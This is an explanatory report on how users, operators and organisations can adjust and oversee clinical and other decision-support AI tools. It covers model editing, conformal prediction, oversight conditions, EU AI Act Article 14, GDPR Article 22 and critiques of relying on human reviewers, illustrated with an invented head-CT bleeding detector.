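Some models are simple enough for people to change by hand. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built a tool called GAM Changer for one such type, the generalized additive model or GAM. A GAM adds up a separate contribution from each input:

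g(y) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Here y is the outcome to predict, β₀ is a constant, and each f is a curve that converts one input, such as age, into points. For a yes-or-no outcome, the sum is the logarithm of the odds, and the function g links it to the probability. Because the contributions are only added together, an editor can redraw the curve for age without changing the others and see exactly what the edit does.

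An editor loads the trained model and a set of past cases. The tool displays one curve at a time. The editor selects a stretch of the curve and drags it, flattens it, draws a straight line across it or forces it to rise or fall steadily. After each change, a panel recalculates the model's accuracy for all cases or for a chosen group. Another panel shows which kinds of people the edit affects most. The software records every edit with a time and a short description, and the editor can add the reason. The editor can undo any edit and must review all edits before saving.

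Wang and colleagues used it with a physician on a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis. The model's temperature curve, based on hospital data from 26,564 children, was roughly right, with high risk at both ends. But it also had a peak at about 96°F with no physiological reason, and a dip between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors were waiting to see if medicine would lower the fever. The physician smoothed out the peak and filled the dip, because a child whose temperature fell in the dip might not trigger a warning.

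Other edits depended on values as much as on medical knowledge. The model lowered the predicted risk for children with extremely low blood pressure. Many of these readings were probably errors, since only 19 of 5,000 children had a reading more than 20 points below normal for their age. The physician raised the predicted risk anyway, preferring false alarms to misses. Wang and colleagues note that they might have made the opposite choice for prostate cancer screening.

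In the pneumonia model, the team removed the effect of asthma and raised the predicted risk for patients over 100, whom the model had treated like people 30 years younger. The age edit affected only 28 past cases, changed two of them from correct predictions to false alarms, and lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004. The panel also showed that most of the affected patients were women, which is unsurprising at that age but could easily have gone unnoticed.

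These accuracy figures are of limited help in judging an edit. Asthmatic patients in the data did die less often, so a model that predicts this will look more accurate than one that doesn't. The edit is right because hospitals would use the prediction to decide whom to admit, and could then withhold the care that kept asthmatic patients alive, a danger that tests on old records can't show. Wang and colleagues accept that an edited model should be judged by how it performs in use, and planned to study the sepsis model in a large hospital.

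Competent people also disagree about what to edit. Seven data scientists tried the tool on a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay a loan. The model gave people with very little debt a lower score than those with slightly more, and five of the seven thought this made sense because such people may have little experience with loans. Two of the five raised the score anyway, one because a model should not "punish people with no debt". Another refused to change it without asking finance experts. All seven gave the tool the highest rating for enjoyment, but they were volunteers who already worked with GAMs. One of them worried that anyone behind the model could now add whatever relationship they wanted.

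The method doesn't work for the head CT tool, because a deep network that reads images has no curve for "harmless calcification" that a radiologist could redraw.

### Feedback that retrains the model

Radiologists can still correct such a network if someone collects their corrections and trains the network on them. Researchers call this interactive machine learning. Users label or correct individual outputs, the developer adds the corrections to the training data and fits a new version, and the operator tests and installs it. Some of the nine adjustable sequences in the review of experiments worked this way. In one, people checked the category a model had assigned to a piece of text and relabelled it if it was wrong. Developers could use these labels to retrain the model, but the users saw no immediate change in the output.

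Retraining has the widest reach of all the methods, because a correction to one scan may change the scores of scans nobody has looked at yet. It also requires the least effort from users, who only have to do their ordinary work, but this makes it difficult for them to know what they are teaching the system. *Toward a Unified Framework for Collaborative Design of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) proposes feeding people's acceptances, rejections and changes back into the system, and warns that users may be correcting the wrong interpretation if the system has misunderstood them. The paper leaves open what the system should do when a user's past preferences conflict with what the present situation seems to require.

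A more serious problem is that the model may learn its users' errors, including those it caused. At its higher threshold, the invented tool raises 60 false alarms and misses ten bleeds. If hurried radiologists accept ten of the false alarms, and overlook three of the missed bleeds because the lack of a flag reassures them, the signed reports will contain 13 errors, all matching the tool's output. A model trained on these reports will tend to repeat the errors, and a test against the same reports will count them as correct, so the new version may appear to have improved.

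A hospital can reduce this risk by having radiologists who haven't seen the flags read a random sample of scans, flagged and unflagged. But this takes time that automatic feedback was supposed to save. The developer should also keep the old version, because nobody can remove a single bad correction from a trained network the way a physician can undo an edit to a curve.

Many products avoid the problem by not learning from users. Brainomix 360 Hyperdensity, for example, uses a locked algorithm, so it will make the same mistake on the next scan no matter how often physicians correct the total.

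### Holding back, or offering several answers

Another option is for the system to give no recommendation when its advice is likely to be wrong or unhelpful. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) built a system that advises people only when advice is likely to benefit them. In a large experiment, people made better decisions with it than with systems that always gave advice.

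*Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* reports that if radiologists had treated every head CT result with a confidence below 60% as suspicious, they would have had to review 73 more scans, 2.46% of the total, and the number of missed bleeds would have fallen from 19 to 16. The algorithm's accuracy is also much higher on the remaining scans, partly because they exclude the hard ones, which someone still has to read.

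Conformal prediction is a more systematic way to decide when one answer isn't enough. The operator chooses a tolerable error rate, α, and gathers calibration cases, meaning scans with a known diagnosis that the model has not trained on. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) describes the calculation for two labels, here "bleeding" and "clear":

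1. For each calibration scan, take the probability that the model gave to the correct label and subtract it from 1. The result is high if the model was badly wrong.
2. Sort the n results from lowest to highest and pick the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 scans and an α of 0.1, this is the 90th.
3. For a new scan, calculate the same quantity for each label, and offer every label whose result is no higher than the one picked.

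If the 90th result is 0.7, a label needs a probability of at least 0.3 to appear. A scan with a 0.9 probability of bleeding gets the label "bleeding", a scan at 0.5 gets both labels, and a scan at 0.2 gets only "clear". A radiologist can treat a pair of labels as an abstention. If new scans come from the same mix as the calibration scans, the correct label will be in the set at least 90% of the time on average. A smaller α produces more pairs, so an operator can adjust it to control the system, much like a threshold.

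However, the 90% applies to all scans together. If 50 in 1,000 show bleeding, a tool could leave "bleeding" out of the set for all 50 and still reach 90%, provided it was right on 900 of the 950 clear scans. Operators can prevent this by calibrating each label separately, but they need enough scans that show bleeding. With eight such scans and an α of 0.1, the cut-off in step 2 would be the ninth of only eight results. By convention it is then infinite, so "bleeding" appears in every set and the tool can never clear a scan. At 5% prevalence, a hospital would have to collect about 180 scans to expect nine with bleeding.

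*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial with three classification tasks. Participants worked without help, with a fixed number of likely answers, or with conformal sets, which list more answers when the model is less certain. In all three tasks, they were more accurate with conformal sets than with the fixed-length lists. The sets did not always make them faster than people without help.

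Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, doubt that the guarantee matches what decision makers need, and the invented numbers support them. The scan at 0.2 got only the label "clear". But if the probabilities are calibrated and a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, any probability above 0.1 warrants a warning under the cost formula. The set meets its coverage guarantee but would still mislead a radiologist who took it as advice on what to do. A calibrated probability would have been more useful here. The trial's result is encouraging for tasks in which people pick the right answer from several, but less so when one kind of error is much worse than another.

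### Written instructions

Users and operators can steer a language model with instructions in ordinary words. An operator writes standing instructions, usually called a system prompt, and the software places them before whatever the user types. The model receives both as one sequence of text and produces its answer piece by piece, with each piece depending on everything before it. The instructions therefore change which answers are likely without changing the model's parameters. A user's request works the same way but lasts only as long as the conversation. When the operator deletes an instruction, it stops affecting answers from the next conversation onward.

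In Ma and colleagues' system for graduate admissions, a specialised model makes the prediction, and a language model lets the reviewer debate each aspect of the application. The system can change its suggestion or compromise during the discussion. In a test on difficult cases, where people and AI were each right only 50–55% of the time, it improved decisions more than an assistant that only explained its suggestions. But a system that can compromise may also adopt a reviewer's mistake, and the reviewer then loses an independent second opinion without noticing.

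Written instructions require almost no technical skill and can express wishes for which no setting exists, but they are vague. "Be cautious about bleeding" could mean more warnings or fewer confident statements, while a threshold of 0.1 has only one meaning. An operator who writes an instruction has to test whether the model's answers change as intended, because language models don't follow every instruction equally well.

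### Reach, speed, reversibility and skill

| Method | Who usually makes the change | Cases affected | Time to take effect | How to undo it | Skill needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Operator, with clinicians | All new cases | Immediate | Restore the old value | Knowledge of costs and error rates |
| Corrected or what-if input | User | One case | Immediate | Re-enter the old value | Knowledge of the case |
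| Rule over the model | Operator | All cases that fit the rule | Immediate, once tested | Delete the rule | Knowledge of the workflow, some programming |
| Edited model | Developer with domain experts | All cases in the edited range | Hours or days | Return to a saved version | Expertise in the subject and the model |
| Retraining | Users supply labels, developer trains | Potentially all cases | Weeks or months | Reinstall the old version | Little for users, a lot for developers |
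| Abstention or sets | Operator | All new cases | Immediate, once calibrated | Restore the old error rate | Statistics |
| Written instruction | Operator or user | All conversations, or one | Immediate | Delete the text | Clear writing, and testing |

The times are approximate, and local approval procedures can make any of them longer. Undoing a setting doesn't undo its effects on patients whose scans have already been processed.

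The methods that users can apply themselves mostly affect a single case. This protects other patients from a user's mistake, but ten radiologists may each correct the same error every night. Operators and developers control the methods that would spare them this work, so in practice the demand that users shape recommendations usually becomes a demand that operators listen to users.

Being able to predict what a change will do matters at least as much as seeing its effect quickly. Lowering a threshold can only add flags, and editing a generalized additive model (GAM) changes a known curve by a known amount. But retraining a model or giving it a new written instruction might change the result for any case, and people can only find out by testing.

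### Does local tuning undo validation?

Regulators and vendors have good reason to distrust local changes to these tools. A vendor tests a tool in one configuration and publishes its error rates. If a hospital then changes the threshold, adds four rules and edits a curve, those rates no longer describe the tool it uses. If 100 hospitals each make their own changes, there are 100 different tools, and perhaps none has been properly tested. The physician who edited the sepsis model discussed the changes with three researchers first, but a busy department might make changes hastily in response to a complaint.

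Leaving the tool's settings unchanged doesn't guarantee the performance the vendor measured either. The vendor tested it on particular patients and scanners, so a hospital with fewer bleeds or thicker scan slices gets different results from the first day. A fixed threshold also reflects a choice, made by someone outside the hospital, about how many false alarms to accept for each bleed detected.

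Supporters of local control can therefore ask for rules on changing settings instead of a ban. First, the vendor tests several settings, and the hospital may choose only among these, as with the presets for the sleep software. The operator logs who made each change, when and why. Before a change goes live, the operator runs the new setting on recent local scans with known diagnoses and compares its errors with those of the old setting, including errors for women, children and other groups. The operator also keeps the old setting ready to restore.

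This reply works well for thresholds and simple rules, where the options are few and the vendor could have tested them all. It is weaker for model edits. Wang and colleagues concede that feedback and reversible edits may not stop people from introducing a harmful bias or manipulating the predictions. Nobody can list the possible results of retraining in advance, so bounds have to apply to the new version's measured performance, and each version needs something close to a new validation.

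Retesting can also miss real changes in accuracy when there are few cases. If a hospital tests a setting on 1,000 scans with 50 bleeds and the tool finds 40, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. A change that makes the tool miss three more bleeds in every 50 might not show up. Small hospitals would need years to collect enough cases, or would have to pool them with other hospitals that use the same setting, which is another argument for a few shared presets.

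Many hospitals are probably not ready for even this much. In a Stanford policy brief, Cheuy, Na and colleagues write that radiology accounts for about 76% of the AI-enabled medical devices that FDA had authorised by December 2025, and that many of these systems run with limited performance monitoring. They propose software that monitors bleeding-detection tools in real time. A hospital that does not know how often its tool is wrong cannot tell whether a new threshold has improved it, and should probably keep the settings the vendor has tested.

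## The view that a person must be able to overrule the system

On the oversight view, control depends mainly on the people who can overrule the system. If a hospital keeps the vendor's settings on its head CT tool, for example, its radiologists can still reject a wrong flag. Vendors and operators cannot foresee every error, so somebody has to notice the errors that get through and stop them from harming a patient. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically one with the authority to influence its operation or its effects.

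The user of a decision support system makes the decision, but being allowed to overrule the system does not ensure that they can. A radiologist who is entitled to reject a flag may not know that it is wrong, or may be too tired to act. Advocates of oversight therefore ask what a person needs, besides permission, to overrule a system when it matters.

### Four conditions

Sterz and colleagues see the main purpose of oversight as reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The four CT departments described below are invented, and each lacks only one of these four conditions.

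Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects, so a stop button that doesn't work provides none. How much causal power an overseer needs depends on the system. The overseer of a factory robot may need a stop button, while the overseer of a tool that rates university applicants may only need to be able to disregard the rating and report the problem to the provider.

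Suppose the CT tool sorts the worklist, and the software gives each radiologist the top scan. A radiologist reads in the referral notes that a patient in 30th place has probably had a bleed, and drags the scan to the top. A minute later the software sorts the list by score again and the scan drops back. Nobody on duty can switch the sorting off. The radiologist knows what is wrong, is wide awake and wants to help, but the patient waits two hours.

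Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what each possible intervention would achieve. In another department, radiologists can reorder the list and suspend the tool whenever they like. One evening the technicians start using a new scanner whose images the tool cannot read. The worklist displays these scans the same way as scans the tool has found clear. An alert and conscientious radiologist leaves them until last, and one of them shows a large bleed. If the worklist had labelled that scan "not analysed", the radiologist would have opened it hours earlier.

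Self-control is the ability to choose any of the available actions and carry it out. People can lose it through lack of sleep, alcohol or a seizure, or because the work is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. A radiologist at the end of a 24-hour shift might see a bleed that the tool has missed, decide to phone the neurosurgeon, and fall asleep before picking up the phone. Usually, though, tired people stop noticing things before that point, so they lose epistemic access too. Sterz and colleagues accept that the conditions can fail together, and suggest that causal power and epistemic access often depend on self-control.

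An overseer has fitting intentions if they want to reduce risks while giving proper weight to other interests. Suppose a department requires a written explanation for every rejected flag but only a click for an accepted one. A radiologist recognises a harmless calcification and could easily reject the flag, but accepts it to get home on time. The patient spends a night in hospital waiting for a second scan. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who have to file a report after each override may stop overriding. They also describe a recruiter who is supposed to correct unfair ratings and to invite only the candidates who look best, but cannot fully do both.

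According to Sterz and colleagues, a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for what happens, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. The radiologist who knowingly accepted a wrong flag is responsible for the patient's extra night, but the one whose worklist re-sorted itself is not responsible for the two-hour wait, even if hospital policy names them as the overseer.

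The definition is difficult to use as a test because it requires "sufficient" causal power and knowledge without saying how much is sufficient. Sterz and colleagues leave this vague on purpose, since different systems need different amounts, and they do not try to settle how much effectiveness is enough in a given setting. The conditions are more useful for finding out what a department lacks, and Sterz and colleagues list 16 factors that support or undermine them. Time pressure, for example, can reduce knowledge, and it can also reduce causal power if the option to reject an output disappears before anyone can use it. Training is the only factor they expect to help with all four conditions.

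### Monitoring and intervening

Gaube and colleagues build on these conditions in their 2026 framework, but they judge the effectiveness of oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They define oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law indicates that they should.

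The word "deliberate" rules out relying on luck. An organisation has to assign people to oversight, train them and give them a place in its structure. If a passing consultant happens to spot a wrong flag, that helps the patient, but the hospital can't count on it happening again.

The two accounts can lead to different judgments of the same person. An overseer who meets all four conditions might spend a year with a tool that makes no serious errors, and so prevent no harm. Sterz and colleagues would still call that person effective. A hospital using the definition by Gaube and colleagues would have nothing to measure until the tool made a serious error, unless the hospital tested the overseer by introducing errors itself.

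Gaube and colleagues divide the work into a task layer and an oversight layer. The task layer contains the job, the AI system, the people who use it and the organisation around them. In the CT example, these are the search for bleeding, the tool, the radiologists, and the hospital's protocols and image archive. The oversight layer has its own task, people, technology and organisation. In the example, a senior radiologist and a safety officer try to catch diagnostic errors and workflow problems, using software that records diagnoses for audit, in whatever time the hospital sets aside. Oversight can take place at more than one level, from the single scan to the whole organisation. At each level, people monitor the task, assess the risk, decide what to do, intervene, and then monitor the effects.

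Writing this down can expose gaps that are hard to see in a policy. A hospital may find that it bought a monitoring dashboard but gave nobody time to look at it. When Gaube and colleagues filled in their template for an automated hiring system, they found two formally designated overseers and a risk that responsibility would be lost between them.

Their account also separates three ways monitoring can fail. The necessary information may be missing, the overseer may not notice it, or the overseer may misinterpret it. In the department with the new scanner, the information was missing. If the screen had shown "not analysed" in tiny grey letters, the radiologist might not have noticed it. A radiologist who took the words to mean "nothing worth analysing" would have misinterpreted them. More training would help prevent that misreading, but it couldn't have supplied the information missing from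 the screen.

### Three aims

Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways oversight can reduce harm. In a handover, people take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, they identify inadequate outputs and decide whether to override them. In synergy, the aim is for people to override wrong outputs and rely on right ones well enough that they and the system together do better than either alone.

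Radiologists can detect most of a tool's errors without achieving synergy, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the tool classifies 100 scans and gets ten wrong, while the radiologists would get eight wrong without it. When they use the tool, they correct seven of its ten errors. If they also reject two of its 90 correct answers, the final reports contain five errors, fewer than either would make alone. If they instead reject six correct answers, the reports contain nine errors, which is fewer than the tool would make alone but more than the radiologists would make without it.

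An organisation that says it has "a human in the loop" should therefore say which aim it means. Handover is the least demanding aim and the least relevant to decision support, because the user already decides every case. A bank that wants its loan officers to catch gross errors can count the errors they catch. A hospital that promises better diagnoses than its radiologists could make alone has to compare the results of the tool alone, the radiologists alone and the two together.

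### The choices open to an air traffic controller

Overruling a system can involve more than accepting or rejecting its recommendation, as the framework's air traffic control case shows. The software forecasts traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, predicts aircraft paths, warns of collisions and recommends routes that avoid them. For example, it might warn that two flights are converging and recommend that one climb. The controllers cannot stop the aircraft while they think.

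The controller can accept the recommendation, override it and turn the flight instead, or modify it, perhaps by ordering a smaller climb because a third aircraft is higher up. If the predicted path looks odd, the controller can ask the pilot, a supervisor or ground staff to check it. If the risk seems high, the controller can temporarily disable that function for some situations and return to manual procedures. The last option is to call technical support or log the problem for engineers to examine later.

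Accepting, overriding and modifying deal only with the two flights. Disabling the function also protects the next pair, and a logged report may eventually lead to a correction that protects everyone. Controllers can combine these choices, for instance by overriding now and reporting afterwards. They have fewer options when time is short, since checking with the pilot is little use when the aircraft are seconds apart.

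Gaube and colleagues also say that controllers consider false alerts and implausible predictions, the system's recent reliability, their own confidence and their workload. Even a good recommendation needs some thought, because the software can solve one conflict and create another. Oversight may fail if controllers are overloaded or if it is unclear whether a controller or a supervisor should act.

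A radiologist cannot modify the advice, but in principle has most of an air traffic controller's other choices, and can reject a flag, ask a colleague, report the problem or request a suspension. Aviation has much more in place to support these choices. Controllers are highly trained for the task, the systems record everything they do, and many organisations have a basic backup system that lets all aircraft land safely. A hospital that offered the same choices without this support would lack most of what makes them work.

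### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU has made this view part of its law. Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and medicine. Under the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, presented in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must build some safeguards into the system. It can leave others to the deployer, the Act's term for the organisation that uses the system, but must identify them first.

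The fourth paragraph lists five things the provider must enable an overseer to do. For each one, the table gives an example from the CT department and the conditions that Sterz and colleagues link to it.

| Duty | What the overseer must be able to do | In the CT department | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance | Know which scans the tool handles badly, and see when it starts to flag far more or fewer than usual | Epistemic access |
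| (b) | Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output (automation bias) | Remember that a long run of correct flags doesn't make the next one correct | Epistemic access, self-control |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know that the absence of a flag doesn't rule out a bleed | Epistemic access |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Sign a report that contradicts the flag, or restore the old order of the worklist | Causal power, self-control |
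| (e) | Intervene in the operation, or stop the system in a safe state | Suspend the tool and go back to the ordinary worklist | Causal power, self-control |

Each duty applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider may not need every measure in every system. Article 26 of the Act also requires the deployer, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A provider can't prevent a hospital from giving the password for the stop function only to someone who works office hours, but the hospital would then have trouble showing that its night staff had the authority they needed.

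Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. According to the text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection firm, the deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. A wrong identification in these fields can deprive someone of their liberty, so the exceptions remove the second check where it may matter most.

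Sterz and colleagues, who analysed the near-final text in 2024, find the list uneven. The stop button is very specific, but the requirement to understand a system's limitations is vague. The list names only automation bias, although many other biases and states, such as exhaustion, also affect overseers. It covers the interpretation of outputs but doesn't mention inputs. A radiologist could interpret a score correctly without knowing that the tool had received the wrong series of images.

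Almost nothing in the text corresponds to fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues point out that the law deals with conduct and that its penalties encourage compliance. Those penalties give a hospital a reason to write a good oversight policy, but they do little to motivate a radiologist who accepts a wrong flag to avoid filling in a form. The duty concerning automation bias is also modest. Providers must help people remain aware of the bias, but awareness does not necessarily remove it.

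The high-risk duties do not bind anyone yet. They were due to start applying in August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The later date should apply to the CT tool.

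### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

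In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in the SCHUFA case that this rule can cover decision support, even though a human decides. SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts, sent a woman's score to a lender, who refused her a loan. SCHUFA maintained that the lender had made the decision, but the German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score almost always led to a refusal.

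The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. It was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation from the lender, who might not know how the agency had calculated the score. The agency would know, but could say that it had not made the decision.

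A company that sells scores therefore cannot avoid Article 22 just by labelling them "decision support". Whether the article applies depends partly on how customers use the scores, which the company may not be able to observe. A score that others rely on heavily is lawful only if an exception applies and the necessary safeguards are in place.

The Court did not say what percentage of agreement counts as drawing strongly on a score, and agreement alone would be a poor measure. Police officers in Spain use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, cites an external audit that found officers followed VioGén's recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers may be deferring to the system, or they may be reaching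 the same conclusions independently. To find out which, an auditor would have to look at how they handle the cases in which the system is wrong.

The ruling applies less clearly to the CT tool, because the hospital runs the tool and employs the radiologists, and no score passes to an outside lender. The legal question would be whether the radiologists really review the scans or only sign what the software suggests. The EDPS does not offer a legal interpretation, but it similarly advises that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were operating autonomously and provide effective oversight.

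### Whether a clinician can review the basis

Under US medical device law, software can be exempt from regulation as a device partly because a clinician can independently review the basis for its advice, and so can overrule it. EU law instead requires that people be able to oversee a system when its risk is high.

To make such a review possible, the FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, users and patients. It should also identify the medical information the software needs and summarise in plain language how the software works, what data its makers used and how well it performed in clinical studies. For each patient, it should show the relevant facts and note any that are missing. A program that recommends a drug from a published guideline could display the guideline and the test results it used,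 so that a doctor could work through the same steps.

FDA also considers whether the clinician has time to review the software's reasoning. This is unlikely in an emergency, so software for time-critical decisions generally fails the test. Of the four conditions, the test mainly concerns epistemic access. It assumes that the clinician has causal power, since the software only recommends, and it leaves self-control and intentions to the clinician.

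This test does not apply to the head CT tool, because the exemption excludes software that analyses medical images. Other software can pass the test without evidence that clinicians review its advice, and FDA does not review exempt software as a device. A hospital that buys exempt software therefore has more reason to check how its doctors use it.

### What overseers need from an interface

The law describes what overseers should be able to do. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked people what they would need in order to do it. They ran four workshops, each with three people who had experience marking tests in computer science or psychology. An AI had already marked 82 student answers, and the participants had 20 minutes to check its work, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Afterwards, the participants discussed the experience and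 built paper models of a better interface.

Most participants began by re-marking every answer and comparing the result with the AI's. They soon found that this was far too slow and gained nothing from the automation. Participants described themselves as frustrated, bored, stressed or useless. One blamed the layout of the answers, which looked like an ordinary exam and brought back old marking habits. Some then switched to checking selected cases, such as answers with zero or full marks. One participant looked for students whom the AI had wrongly failed, and had a better experience than the others.

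Faas and colleagues identified four needs in these discussions. Overseers want to understand their role, including which errors they are responsible for. They want to understand what the AI does well and badly and how it reaches a result. They want their work to matter. They also want contact with other people, and sometimes with the AI as a kind of colleague.

The paper models met these needs with fairly simple features. All the groups added ways to sort or group the answers, so that an overseer could start with the borderline or unusual ones. Several showed how certain the AI was, and one participant wanted to begin with its least certain marks, "where they need me most". Other features included progress bars, reminders to take a break and a shared board for odd answers. One group drew a dancing penguin to represent the AI. Faas and colleagues warn that such human-like features could make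 overseers more biased or too reliant on the system.

Two groups left out a button for accepting or rejecting each answer, because it tempted them to mark everything again. One of them also separated finding errors from fixing them. This complicates Article 14, which puts the power to override at the centre of oversight. The participants seemed to think they would oversee the system better with fewer opportunities to correct individual results. This could suit the senior radiologist who audits a month of reports, but it would not suit the radiologist on duty, who has to reach a conclusion about every scan.

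The workshops show what twelve people aged 20 to 32 wanted after a short task in a field with no emergencies. Faas and colleagues did not test whether the new interfaces would help anyone find more errors. Their observation that experts slip back into doing the task themselves probably applies more widely, because this requires only an old habit and a familiar-looking screen.

### Can people do what the law asks of them?

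The most serious objection to the oversight view is that people are bad at the task it requires of them. Organisations often buy a system because it performs better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this point about industrial automation in 1983. In a passage that the EDPS quotes, she observes that an operator cannot check in real time whether a computer is following its rules correctly, and concludes that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task". If she is right, Article 14 requires providers to enable oversight that no interface can make possible.

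The EDPS accepts much of this. It rejects several common assumptions about oversight, including that people and machines naturally complement each other and that operators know when to step in. It also argues that explanations can give people false confidence, because they tend to clarify routine cases but are little help with the unusual ones, where oversight matters most.

But many of its examples concern people who never had a fair chance to overrule the system. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or even prohibited changes. How people perform under such conditions shows very little about what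 they are capable of.

The EDPS therefore describes what an organisation must provide for oversight to be real. Overseers need decent working conditions and enough time for each case. They must be able to override the system without fearing for their position, and the organisation should not use them as scapegoats when the system fails. Their training should include examples of the system's failures and how to deal with them. The interface should be clear, avoid overloading them, and encourage them to think critically. They also need expertise in the subject, since someone who can't read a CT scan can't check a tool's analysis of it.

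Good intentions also depend partly on the employer. The EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from an AI that was not. The researchers found that participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and that they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. Telling them they could override the system would not have made the outcomes much fairer.

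Organisations can also depend less on any one person's alertness, for example by having two people assess a case. If two radiologists each catch 70% of the tool's errors, and they miss errors independently, together they catch 91%, because both miss only 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. The improvement is smaller if they tend to miss the same errors, which is likely when both have seen the flag or when one has seen the other's conclusion. The EDPS therefore distinguishes between having a second person review the first decision and having two people judge the case without knowing each other's answers. Separate judgements protect better against shared error, but they take twice as much of the radiologists' time.

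To counter boredom among airport security screeners, Threat Image Projection inserts realistic images of weapons and other threats into their X-ray pictures at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells them whether they noticed. A hospital could similarly add an occasional old scan on which the tool was wrong, with safeguards to keep it out of real patients' records. This would help radiologists stay alert, and it would also measure how often they notice the tool's errors, which the law assumes they will do. If they caught only ten of 50 such errors, the hospital would know that their right to overrule the tool protected very few patients.

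The hospital would then have to decide what to do with the tool. The EDPS insists that oversight cannot make up for a system that is unreliable or violates people's rights, and that organisations may neglect testing because they assume somebody will catch the errors. In the CT department, better training or more time per scan might raise the number of errors caught. If they didn't, the hospital could limit the tool to scans on which it rarely fails, or stop using it. The radiologists cannot make that choice themselves. They also depend on their employer for most of what they need to oversee the tool well, from manageable shifts to protection when they disagree with it.

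## The view that control belongs to the organisation

The organisational view holds that control lies mainly with the institution, and that a person who reviews one case at a time cannot make up for the institution's bad decisions. A radiologist who rejects a wrong flag from the head CT tool protects one patient, but the hospital decides whether the tool runs at all, at which threshold, on whose scans and with how many radiologists on duty, and these decisions affect everyone who has a scan there. Supporters disagree about how much freedom the reviewer should keep. Some want the organisation to add its own checks, while others also want it to restrict what the reviewer may decide.

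### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other papers from around the world. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction, as when a judge decides whether to follow a recommendation to release a defendant before trial. He found three approaches to human oversight and thinks none of them works.

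Twenty of the documents restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. This protects few people, because in courts and child welfare agencies a person usually makes the final decision. An agency can also escape the restriction by having an employee sign whatever the algorithm produces. Many of these laws let people request a human review afterwards, but by then the decision has harmed them, and they may not know they can ask.

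Another 14 rely on professional discretion. For example, the maker of COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants in US courts will be arrested again, acknowledges that the tool makes mistakes and encourages staff to override it where appropriate. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use it in sentencing on the understanding that they would exercise discretion. Green replies that people, including experts, are generally bad at judging when to depart from an algorithm's advice.

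The remaining seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines it precisely. They suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all other relevant information instead of depending on the algorithm. In most high-stakes settings reviewers can already disagree, and Green sees little evidence that this improves results.

His second criticism is that these policies may lead officials to adopt an algorithm they would otherwise have rejected, because they believe a reviewer will catch its errors. When the algorithm harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer. So a safeguard that doesn't work may be worse than none, because it makes a faulty system easier to approve.

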